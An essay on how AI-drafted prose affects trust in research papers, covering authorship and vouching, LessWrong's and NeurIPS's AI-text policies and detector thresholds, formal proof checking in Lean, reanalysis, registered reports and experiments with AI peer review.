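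Scientists might lose less than students do when AI writes for them. A geologist who has spent three years on a set of samples won't forget what they show because a model wrote the abstract. A student with 20 minutes to write about loyalty may form a view only by writing, which would fit the finding by Abdulhai and colleagues that heavy AI users more often wrote essays that took no side. But a research paper has many more places than a short essay where a gap in the reasoning can go unnoticed.

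The experiments also don't show whether skipping the drafting harms the paper or its author. If drafting would have exposed the irrigation problem, a team that skips drafting publishes a less sound paper. If the trial was sound anyway, the paper is just as good, but a doctoral student who never learned to build the argument may design a worse trial next time. The quizzes and recall tests measure only the second kind of harm. To measure the first, researchers would have to give teams data with a hidden flaw, have some draft the paper and others spend the same amount of time questioning a model's draft, and compare how many in each group found the flaw. If the two groups did equally well, drafting would be a replaceable check, as in the weak version.

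Until somebody runs that test, authors can keep most of the benefit without writing every sentence. *Expert writing, ChatGPT-like tools and originality* distinguishes writing for thinking from writing for text. The Henan team could do its writing for thinking in rough Chinese notes on how it chose the plots, what it compared and what else might explain the result, and leave the finished English to a model. The notes are most useful before sowing, because a team that finds the irrigation problem then can still move the plots, whereas by the time it writes the paper it can only weaken its claim.

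## What does a reader lose if no author stands behind the sentences?

The Henan team can go back to its field and check which plots lie beside the irrigation channel. A reader in another country can't, and has to take the team's word for how it chose the plots. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that scientists constantly rely on evidence they cannot inspect, and therefore on the people who report it.

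Hardwig's formula for this is that person B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe something. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the doctor is B and the team that ran the trial is A. The doctor has evidence that the team knows what it is talking about, but the team has the evidence that the drug works. The doctor may also be relying on a guideline committee, which relied on a review, which relied on the trial. Hardwig says that however long the chain is, it must end with someone who has the evidence.

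Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors from an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. One of them, William Bugg, told him that preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Five groups then went through 2.5 million pictures to find 47 events involving charmed particles, a short-lived kind of matter. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

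His argument doesn't require the people who vouch for a paper to have written it. According to Bugg, a few physicists who had worked most closely on the data drafted the article. The other authors then revised it, and the team met to argue about how to analyse the data and present the results.

### What vouching adds to a true sentence

Vouching for a statement means checking it and then taking responsibility for its truth. Suppose the Henan paper reports a second trial and includes the sentence "we assigned the plots at random". The agronomist who drew the lots might have written that sentence, or a model might have guessed correctly because field trials usually work that way.

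The sentence is true in both versions, but in the second the authors may be unable to say how they made the draw, and they wouldn't have noticed if the model had guessed wrong. If another team repeats the trial and gets a different result, asking the authors about the plots may not help.

Unchecked sentences make checked ones less believable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a statement such as "plots were assigned by lot" is true 95 percent of the time when an author has checked it and 65 percent of the time when a model has guessed it. If half of all papers are of each kind and readers can't tell them apart, they should give every such statement an 80 percent chance of being true. An agronomist who drew the lots and checked the sentence loses 15 percentage points of credibility because other authors left theirs unchecked.

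When a model runs the analysis, the evidence is in its code and output files, and an author who has examined those can vouch for the result. An author who has read only the model's summary is in the doctor's position and shouldn't sign as though they were on the trial team.

### The testimony argument

LessWrong is an online forum whose members write a lot about reasoning and AI. In November 2025 a member who posts as TsviBT published *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), which makes a stronger claim than Hardwig's. Its argument has four steps:

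1. When people share words, readers care about the thinking that produced the words at least as much as about the words.
2. As of 2025, text from a language model doesn't have that thinking behind it.
3. Such text therefore can't do the job that a person's words do.
4. So people shouldn't share it as though somebody wrote it, and it is unwise to read it on those terms.

The first step relies on the idea that someone who asserts a claim also conveys that they believe it, have good reason to, and will answer questions about it. They also stake some reputation on it, because listeners remember who has been right about what. TsviBT thinks an author who blames the model for an error is cheating by trying to keep it off their record.

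Listeners also need to know where a claim started. If Bob and Carol both say that Alice is dishonest, but both heard it from Eve, there is only one witness. Scientists can sometimes catch this by following citations. This is harder when two authors have asked the same model to explain a result, since both papers may contain the same mistaken explanation without citing a common source.

The second step has held up worst. TsviBT wrote that a model's text has no mind behind it that runs experiments or corrects itself, and commenters objected that models were already investigating problems and revising their answers. TsviBT replied that models don't do the sort of investigation that creates new concepts. That reply is harder to defend now that a model has supplied the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm. But the conclusion can hold without this step. One commenter wrote that even if models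 have minds, a model's text is "not your testimony".

### Two identical texts

The obvious objection is that readers see only the text, so if a person and a model produce the same paragraph, it is hard to see how one could be worth more than the other. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, calls model-written texts that nobody can distinguish from human ones "epistemic doppelgängers".

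TsviBT argues that what a reader should make of a text, and how they should deal with whoever published it, depends on how the text came about. A reader may want to ask what the author considered and rejected, or watch the idea develop over later papers. TsviBT adds that a person's text and a model's are never identical in practice, because a person's choice of words shows how they are thinking. TsviBT would rather read a muddled attempt to say something true than a smooth version from a model, since the reader may be able to work out what the writer meant. Kurt Heegner's paper on class numbers is a good example, though mathematicians took about fifteen years to work it out.

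Another commenter imagined two posts to show when authorship matters. The first gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1. The second collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of atrocities. The first post would be just as valuable if a model wrote it, because anyone can check the number, but the second would be worthless if a model made it up.

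Most research papers contain some claims that readers can check for themselves and others that they have to take on trust. A reader can verify a theorem with a computer-checked proof regardless of who wrote it, but can't check "We discarded two samples because the freezer failed" from the page. The methods section is where readers depend most on somebody having been there, though authors may think of it as the dullest part of the paper and the safest to leave to a model.

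### Can an author vouch for words they didn't write?

Another commenter argued that most communication is about the world, so readers care more about whether a text is accurate than about who produced it. People should want a model's predictions if they beat those of human experts, and its account of an experiment if everyone would learn faster and more accurately from it than from the researcher's own. TsviBT largely agreed but said the commenter had left out claims that are hard to verify, where a person stakes their reputation on having weighed the evidence. Much of what an experimental paper reports is hard to verify.

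Authors can meet that condition by checking the model's text line by line. TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens if authors check carefully enough that they would have changed anything wrong, but expects them to end up rewriting most of the text. TsviBT also says that anyone who has investigated a subject thoroughly can write something better than the model did. A commenter called this false, because making text readable is a separate skill. The commenter is right about the ecologist in Nepal, who may understand her streams perfectly and still write worse English than a model.

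Lawyers often draft witnesses' written statements, and courts accept a statement as evidence once the witness signs it and can be questioned about it. But since 2021 England's Business and Property Courts have required trial witness statements to be in the witness's own words where practicable, after judges complained that lawyers were doing too much of the drafting.

In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline, tested its antidepressant paroxetine against an older drug and a placebo in 275 adolescents, in a trial known as Study 329. On the main outcomes the company had specified in advance, paroxetine did not do significantly better than the placebo. An internal company document from 1998 said it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trial had not demonstrated efficacy.

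The company hired a medical communications firm, whose writer Sally Laden prepared the first draft of the article. A leading child psychiatry journal published it in 2001 under 22 names, led by Martin Keller of Brown University. The article concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective, and thanked Laden for editorial assistance. Keller later testified that he tended not to look at the huge printouts of itemised data. In 2015 independent researchers reanalysed the trial in the *BMJ*. Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. The patients on paroxetine also had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

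The fault in Study 329 was that 22 people put their names to a conclusion the data didn't support. Laden's drafting wasn't a fault in itself, because a professional writer can improve an honest paper. The experiments on claim drift showed that a language model can overstate a finding without the drug company's motive, and Study 329 is a warning that eminent authors may not catch it. The names did have some use afterwards, because lawyers could question Keller under oath.

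Some authors now can't answer even friendly questions about their own papers. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the machine-learning journal TMLR, invited authors from ten papers facing desk rejection to talk to him. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅* (2026), a Chinese news report, one paper's authors withdrew it, one author was too busy and another didn't turn up. Shah met authors from the other seven papers, and for three of those papers they couldn't answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol meant. According to TMLR's summary, most authors failed on basic or technical questions about their own work. Papers already facing rejection aren't typical, so this doesn't show how common the problem is. Hardwig doubted that a layperson's questions could expose any but the more obvious impostors. Shah is an expert, but a layperson could also have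 asked what a symbol meant.

### LessWrong's labelled blocks

LessWrong turned the testimony argument into a rule. Its earlier policy required people who wrote with AI to spend at least one minute per 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice the style requirement amounted to a ban, which the moderators enforced mostly consistently on newcomers and very inconsistently on established members.

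In March 2026 LessWrong's moderators announced a policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, and cited TsviBT's essay as an influence. Authors must put text that a model wrote or substantially edited in a marked block that names the model, even if a person has revised the model's text. Light editing by a model is exempt, as are facts or arguments that the author found with a model's help and wrote up personally. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector.

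The announcement drops the claim that models have no thoughts, because its argument requires only that someone other than the author produced the words. In its example, a reader asks why an author is so confident of something, and the author rereads the text and realizes they aren't. It warns that editing by a model often causes the same problem, because the model adds qualifiers and replaces words in ways the author wouldn't endorse and may not notice.

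Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who posts there, objected that the policy seemed to cover his own method. He dictates a rough draft, has a model tidy it in his style, and edits the result. He suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. One moderator answered that people can't be trusted to judge this, and another said that even highly rated members get it wrong too often. Another commenter asked what use a policy is if the moderators don't trust the people it applies to.

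The moderators then told Nanda that his posts were fine, since the detector had scored them at zero and he was unlikely to disown anything in them when questioned. The second reason is a test of whether the author vouches for the text. It is a better test than the policy's literal wording, which would have put posts he had checked and endorsed in a labelled block. But moderators can apply it only to people whose work they know, so the site relies on the detector for strangers.

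### The NeurIPS position papers

In 2026, NeurIPS applied a similar rule to strangers submitting to its position paper track, which publishes arguments about how the field should develop rather than experiments. Authors had to write the papers themselves and could use AI on the main text only for copy-editing or similar small changes. They could use AI in the research behind a paper, but had to state how and attest that they had followed the rule.

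The chairs ran all 969 submissions through Pangram, the AI-text detector, which divides a paper into windows of text and flags each window that it judges to be AI-generated. With the usual windows of 250 to 350 words, Pangram flagged every window in 273 papers. The chairs worried that a long window might be flagged because of a few AI-written sentences, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of papers with at least 90 percent of their windows flagged fell from 42.7 to 12.7 percent. They then set these thresholds:

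| Windows flagged | Other condition | Decision | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected, normally without appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had another desk rejection, or several solo papers with at least one over the threshold | Rejected, normally without appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | Rejected, normally without appeal | 22 |
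| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

Altogether they rejected 178 submissions (18.4 percent) and asked the authors of 123 more (12.7 percent) to show that they had complied.

The chairs accept that an author can use AI responsibly by verifying every line and making sure the model only rephrases human ideas. But nobody can tell from the finished text whether an author did this, and with so many papers apparently breaking the rule, the chairs didn't think they could rely on authors' declarations. Reviewers would then have to do the checking that authors may have skipped. The chairs argue that the research community shouldn't have to do the work of telling careful users from careless ones, and that letting a model write an argumentative paper has little benefit to justify that work.

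Other editors have faced the same shift in how much effort submissions take. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) notes that the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting new submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated.

Authors who received a request for evidence had until 15 June 2026 to share an online version of the paper with its editing history. They had to identify a draft from before they used AI that already contained the substance, the version just after the model's heaviest edits, and the submitted paper. They also had to show that the model had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits. The chairs said they would consider well-motivated equivalents and that they expect such records to become standard.

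This is a sensible test because it checks whether the thinking came before the model's prose. It is also hard on people who didn't know they would need their drafts, since the published rule required a declaration and an attestation but didn't mention saving drafts. Somebody who worked in one file on a laptop and overwrote it every evening may have done all the thinking and have no record of it. A dishonest author could have a model write a rough "early draft" afterwards, though weeks of editing history are harder to fake.

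### Objections to the NeurIPS decision

The 77 papers in the first row were rejected because of a detector score alone. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, calls it bad practice to reject a paper as AI-written based only on a detector such as Pangram, and says people should check every case.

The chairs cite audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1 percent, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper in 969. Their own tests can't confirm a rate that low. They tried ten passages for each permitted use of AI and saw no false flags, but a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of such passages would still get that result about one time in eighteen. But a 5,000-word paper has about 50 windows, and at least 40 must be flagged to reach the 80 percent threshold, so scattered errors won't reach it. The risk is to an author whose ordinary style or permitted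 polishing sets off the detector on page after page.

According to an AI-generated summary of a Reddit post on PulseAugur, a researcher ran Pangram on papers by the track's own chairs and got scores from 24 to 69 percent, but said this didn't necessarily mean that AI had written them. This second-hand report is weak evidence, and Pangram's usual window size gives much higher scores than the one the chairs used. But a 2026 submission that scored 69 percent on the chairs' settings would have been rejected without appeal if its authors had declared no AI use.

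The thresholds also let some AI-written papers through. When the chairs tested ten position papers written by ChatGPT, three scored below 90 percent with the 100-word windows. The chairs accepted such misses because they were trying to avoid false accusations.

A harder objection concerns authors whom the detector judged correctly. A philosopher who had a model draft a position paper, then checked and corrected every sentence, could vouch for it as fully as Hardwig's physicists could for theirs. The chairs would still reject it. Schuklenk would accept it with the philosopher as guarantor, and Munger, who would judge only the result, presumably would too. The chairs could reply, using the invented figures above, that a reader who can't tell careful papers from careless ones can't give the careful ones the credit they deserve. But instead of rejecting both, the chairs could have asked all 301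 groups of authors for their drafts, and those who had checked their papers might have been able to prove it.

One part of the scheme rewards honesty. Authors with 50 to 80 percent of their windows flagged generally kept their place if they had declared their use of AI, and lost it if they had denied it or said nothing. Readers have good reason to doubt the rest of a paper if its authors misstated how they wrote it.

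NeurIPS had a different rule for its main track that year. NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to document important or unusual uses of AI in their methods, but doesn't require them to disclose routine ones such as grammar editing, according to the reviewing guidelines for its evaluations and datasets track, which follows the main-track policy. Authors may use AI but remain fully responsible for the text, figures and references. ICLR went further for its 2026 conference and considered the case of a model producing an entire piece of research, but still required a human author for accountability.

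So a researcher could have used a model to draft an experimental paper for the main NeurIPS track, while another track rejected an argument written the same way. The chairs of that other track defend their rule by saying that a model's prose adds little to an argument. But a reviewer can test an argument by reading it, whereas if an experimental paper reports that a freezer failed, no reader can tell from the text whether it did. The main-track rule makes an author answerable if the report turns out to be false, but readers still can't know beforehand whether anyone checked it.

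## How can research be judged without relying on its prose?

Readers wouldn't need to trust a paper's prose if they could check the work behind it. In mathematics, a computer can now check the work without using the prose. In most other fields, readers can check part of the work and have to trust the authors about the rest.

### A theorem that a computer checked

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem since 2008. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had found the proof on the third day of a run. The conjecture is a statement about polynomials. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis showed that if it is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

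Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) compares such a polynomial to a dial wired to on-off switches. In its example the dial reads 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, where each x is 1 when its switch is on and 0 when it is off. A switch's influence is the squared change in the reading from flipping it, averaged over all switch settings. Flipping switch 4 always moves the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Switch 3 has an influence of 0.01. Switches 1 and 2 have 0.02 each, because flipping one changes the reading only when the other is on.

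The conjecture applies to any dial whose reading stays between 0 and 1, however many switches it has. If the reading has variance v and no term in its formula multiplies more than d switches together, at least one switch must have an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d. Turturean (2026) proved this with a power of seven in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*.

The proof also passed Lean, a proof checker. To use Lean, somebody writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language in which each symbol has one exact meaning. Lean translates this into a much simpler language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel is separate so that people can trust a proof without trusting the rest of the software.

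Until recently, people had to translate proofs into formal language by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic used AI to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Good writing doesn't help a faulty proof pass the kernel's check. Turturean had a model write the first draft of the paper, then edited it and took responsibility for its correctness. A reader who distrusts both the draft and the editing still has good reason to believe the theorem, because the kernel checked the formal proof, not the paper. With such a tool in 1952, Kurt Heegner could have shown that his proof was sound despite its style, though he would have had to write out the steps he only hinted at.

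### What Lean leaves to readers

The kernel can't check that the formal theorem is the one the author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean statement looks right, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

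That mistake would soon be discovered, because a false statement has no proof for the kernel to accept. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. According to a standard theorem, every continuous function on a compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends) attains its maximum, which means there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. If a translator swaps the order of x and y, the statement becomes that for every y there is an x where the function is at least as high as at y, which is trivial because x can be y itself. This is claim drift between English and a formal language. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives this example, and its pilot study found that 19 percent of an AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis had changed the meaning in some way.

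Even accurate Lean code may prove less than a reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers settles a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily assume that Lean has checked the main result.

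Turturean avoids this by naming the two statements that Lean checked. One restates the conjecture in its original form, so a mathematician can compare a few lines of Lean with the published conjecture instead of reading nearly 60 pages. Lean didn't check the consequence for quantum computers, which rests on an argument that Aaronson and Ambainis published in 2014 and that other experts have had years to examine.

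The comparison can be much longer. In the wave of formal proofs in October 2026 and since, some theorems have needed thousands of lines of definitions before anybody could state them. For the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the most unusual groups. For high-stakes cases, the Lean manual recommends writing the theorem in a separate, trusted file and using a tool to confirm that the proof matches it, though somebody still has to get the trusted file right.

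A correct theorem can also come with a wrong explanation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The proof factored x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although the polynomial equals 1. The model used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², in its code, which passed Lean's check, so the check did not reveal the error in the written proof.

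They also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean code. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result requires five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and the theorem is true either way. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's sharper estimate elsewhere can't rely on Lean for it.

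People also still have to understand the result. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), written two days after the announcement, Aaronson said he hadn't yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman also accepts results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them himself.

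Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) wrote an exposition in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* to help others understand the proof. They accepted a weaker bound so that they could present the proof in four main steps and connect each step to earlier research. The Lean proof assistant can't explain a proof this way, and much of such an exposition's usefulness comes from good prose.

The theorem rules out one kind of quantum speedup, on yes-or-no questions about random data, and doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. Aaronson also complains that a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the proof meant the end of quantum supremacy, the ability of quantum computers to outperform ordinary ones. A proof checker can't catch a bad summary of a true theorem.

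### Rerunning the analysis

Most research has no formal proof, but many papers depend on calculations that another person can repeat. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90 percent of GDP had shrunk by 0.1 percent a year on average. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained their spreadsheet and found that a formula left out five countries. He and two co-authors also objected to the omission of some years and the weighting of countries. They calculated average growth of 2.2 percent instead.

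Nobody could have found the faulty formula by reading the article, however well or badly it was written. Rerunning the spreadsheet shows what effect the weighting has, but economists still have to argue about which weights are right.

Reanalysing or replicating a study used to take a skilled person days or weeks. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and Yang in which AI agents reanalysed and replicated published studies with a high success rate when the data and code were accessible. A journal could therefore rerun the analysis in every submission that includes its data and code before sending it to reviewers. Authors who can't share their data, such as medical researchers with confidential patient records, would need another arrangement, perhaps a trusted person who runs the code on site.

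A successful rerun shows that the numbers in a paper follow from its data, but not that the data are any good. If the team in Henan shared its wheat spreadsheet, anybody could reproduce the 8 percent gain, but they couldn't tell from the file that the treated plots lay beside the irrigation channel unless somebody had recorded the plots' positions. If a broken scale had given the wrong yields, every rerun would use the same wrong yields. Many of Diederik Stapel's results would also have passed, since he could have shared the numbers he invented.

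### Protocols written in advance

Before collecting data, researchers can deposit a registered protocol, which is a dated plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Readers can compare the plan with the paper to see whether the authors changed the main outcome after looking at the results. The *BMJ* team that reanalysed Study 329 could make this comparison because the drug company had specified its main outcomes beforehand.

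In a registered report, a journal goes further and has reviewers judge the plan before any results exist. If they approve it, the journal agrees to publish whatever the study finds, as long as the researchers follow the plan. In 2021 the psychologist Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but it is hard to believe that 96 percent of the hypotheses psychologists test are correct.

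Reviewers of a registered report can't be swayed by a persuasive discussion of the results, because it hasn't been written yet. But they still read prose, and a model can write a fluent plan. A model would probably write "We will assign the plots by lot" whether or not the farm manager intends to do it. Registration helps only if somebody checks that the team followed the plan. A plan, like rough notes, could have exposed the irrigation problem before sowing.

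A carefully planned study can also address an unimportant question or use a poor measure. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) describes preregistration, replication and robustness checks as useful prompts for thought. If journals require them of every study, however, authors may focus on looking rigorous and neglect theory and exploratory work. Registered protocols could then become a sign of quality that authors learn to imitate, as good prose did.

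### AI reviewers against paid experts

An AI reviewer can read every line of a paper and its appendices without getting tired, so it might depend less on a clear introduction than a hurried person does. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with 134 unusually good human reviews of 124 papers. Academics had submitted the papers between 2019 and 2026 to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before authors send them to journals. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated their review as high or very high quality.

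Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the anonymised manuscript and the guidelines the human reviewers had followed, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, judged the human and AI reviews without being told which was which, and former editors of major journals judged a sample.

The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews. AI judges tend to like AI prose, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. These are good precautions, and the human editors' agreement makes it unlikely that style explains the whole result.

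The service asked reviewers to help authors improve their papers, not to decide whether a journal should publish them. The study therefore shows that AI can write better comments, but doesn't test whether it would choose better papers. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the comments led to better revisions. They point out that two other recent comparisons had conflicting results. On 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, while two editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

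AI reviewers seem to be weaker at choosing papers. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers, and the two strongest, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. These models are older than Opus 4.8, and a journal could set a stricter threshold for acceptance. AI reviewers have also given good marks to unsound papers, and Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that they are easy to mislead.

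An AI reviewer does not have to be very good at finding errors to match human reviewers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could find some such flaws. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that at AAAI-26, an AI conference that gave 22,977 papers an AI review alongside the human ones, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher at identifying technical errors. Verma adds that respondents thought the AI reviews made too much of minor issues.

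This suggests using AI reviewers to look for errors that a person can then confirm, rather than to give scores. Their scores also depend on the prose, as the tests with polished papers showed. Bhargava and colleagues propose that journals run their own AI reviewer first and let authors respond to its report before human reviewers see the report or the response.

Reviewers who read the same AI report may start to make the same mistakes. Suppose a paper has three reviewers whose errors are independent. If reading the AI report raised the correlation between their errors to 0.5, the average of their opinions would be only as precise as that of one and a half independent reviewers. A journal could reduce this problem by having reviewers write down their own judgement before they open the report.

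### The ICML experiment

Kim and colleagues worked with ICML, a leading machine-learning conference that received 24,661 submissions in 2026, to test what happens when human reviewers can use AI. Reviewers followed either a strict policy that banned language models or a permissive one that let them use the models to understand the paper and polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

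Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the strict one.

| Outcome | Strict policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence of reviewers (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

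Only the differences in length and in the area chairs' ratings were clearly larger than chance would explain. Longer reviews tended to get higher ratings, and adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful. Editors who judge reviewers by their reports may therefore have the same trouble with prose as reviewers who judge authors by their papers.

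The experiment compares two policies, but many reviewers didn't follow theirs. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the strict policy said they had used a language model, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive policy reported a use that their policy prohibited. The organisers also randomly assigned some willing reviewers to one of the policies. Pangram classified 48.2 percent of a sample of reviews from the strict group as human-written, compared with 35.4 percent from the permissive group.

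On papers with reviewers from both groups, the average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a margin of error of about 0.07. The Pangram figures suggest that the policy changed how only 13 in 100 reviewers worked. If so, AI could have moved those reviewers' scores by about half a point and the overall difference would still be within the margin of error. The survey suggests that the policy changed many more people's behaviour, in which case any effect on their scores must be much smaller. The results are good evidence that allowing limited AI help won't change which papers a conference accepts, but they are only weak evidence of what would happen if AI did the judging.

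### Limits, videos and desk rejections

Some institutions have changed what they ask of authors instead of how they review papers. STOC 2027, the theoretical computer science conference, limits authors to five submissions each, makes the submissions public under the authors' names, and asks for a video of an author explaining each one. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

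The preprint server arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month since 1 October 2026. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September.

| Rule | What it tests | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| STOC's limit of five submissions | Volume | Five unsound papers by one author |
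| STOC's video | An author's understanding | A well-rehearsed explanation of a flawed proof |
| arXiv's limit of two papers a month | Volume | Any paper that is one of the two |
| Desk rejection after a quick reading | Whatever an editor notices in a few minutes | An unsound paper in good prose |
| Desk rejection for invented references | Whether the authors checked their citations | A bad experiment with real references |

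Submission limits don't improve any single paper, but they can give reviewers more time for each one and authors a reason to submit only their best work. So far, submissions have kept rising. STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions in November, after about 800 at each of the two previous conferences, and arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. Submissions might have risen even more without the limits.

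A video is a more direct test of whether an author can vouch for a paper. An author could memorise a script that a model wrote, so live questions would be better, as when Nihar Shah talked to authors whose papers faced desk rejection. STOC would need many volunteers to question authors about 1,665 papers. Videos may also bring back a disadvantage for authors with weak English, who can polish a paper with a model but may still sound hesitant on camera. A viewer could mistake this hesitancy for poor understanding. STOC could reduce the problem by letting authors speak their own language with subtitles.

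Desk rejection saves the most reviewing time, but it also depends most on what an editor can see at a glance. Stricter desk rejection is safest when editors can point to a fact, such as an invented reference or code that doesn't run. ICML used desk rejection to penalize conduct, rejecting 497 submissions because a reviewer among their authors had broken the strict policy, so the rejected papers may have been sound.

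### Why the field matters

Times Higher Education's *AI peer review needs to be peer-reviewed* says that reviewers must decide whether a result is new, correct and valuable, and that the way they judge correctness and value depends heavily on the field. Mathematics is the only field where a computer can settle correctness almost completely. Even there it can't judge value, since the proof checker Lean would accept a correct proof of a dull theorem just as it would accept one of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

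Computational research is the next easiest to check, because other people can rerun a simulation or test a program on new data. They can also rerun the statistics from a wheat trial, but the best check is for another team to grow wheat on other land, which takes a season and requires funding. A drug trial is harder still, because repeating it means recruiting hundreds more patients.

In history and philosophy, much of the contribution is the text itself. Suppose a historian argues from private letters that a minister wanted a war. Other historians can check the quotations in the archive, but the case that he wanted the war and didn't just expect it lies in the historian's argument. If a model changes "wanted" to "expected" while polishing the prose, it changes the thesis.

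A philosophy paper's whole argument is on the page, so a reviewer can discount its style by restating the argument as numbered premises and checking whether the conclusion still follows. This works for a paper on whether lying is ever permissible. A critic's close reading of a poem would lose most of its value if restated this way, because readers come partly for the critic's choice of words.
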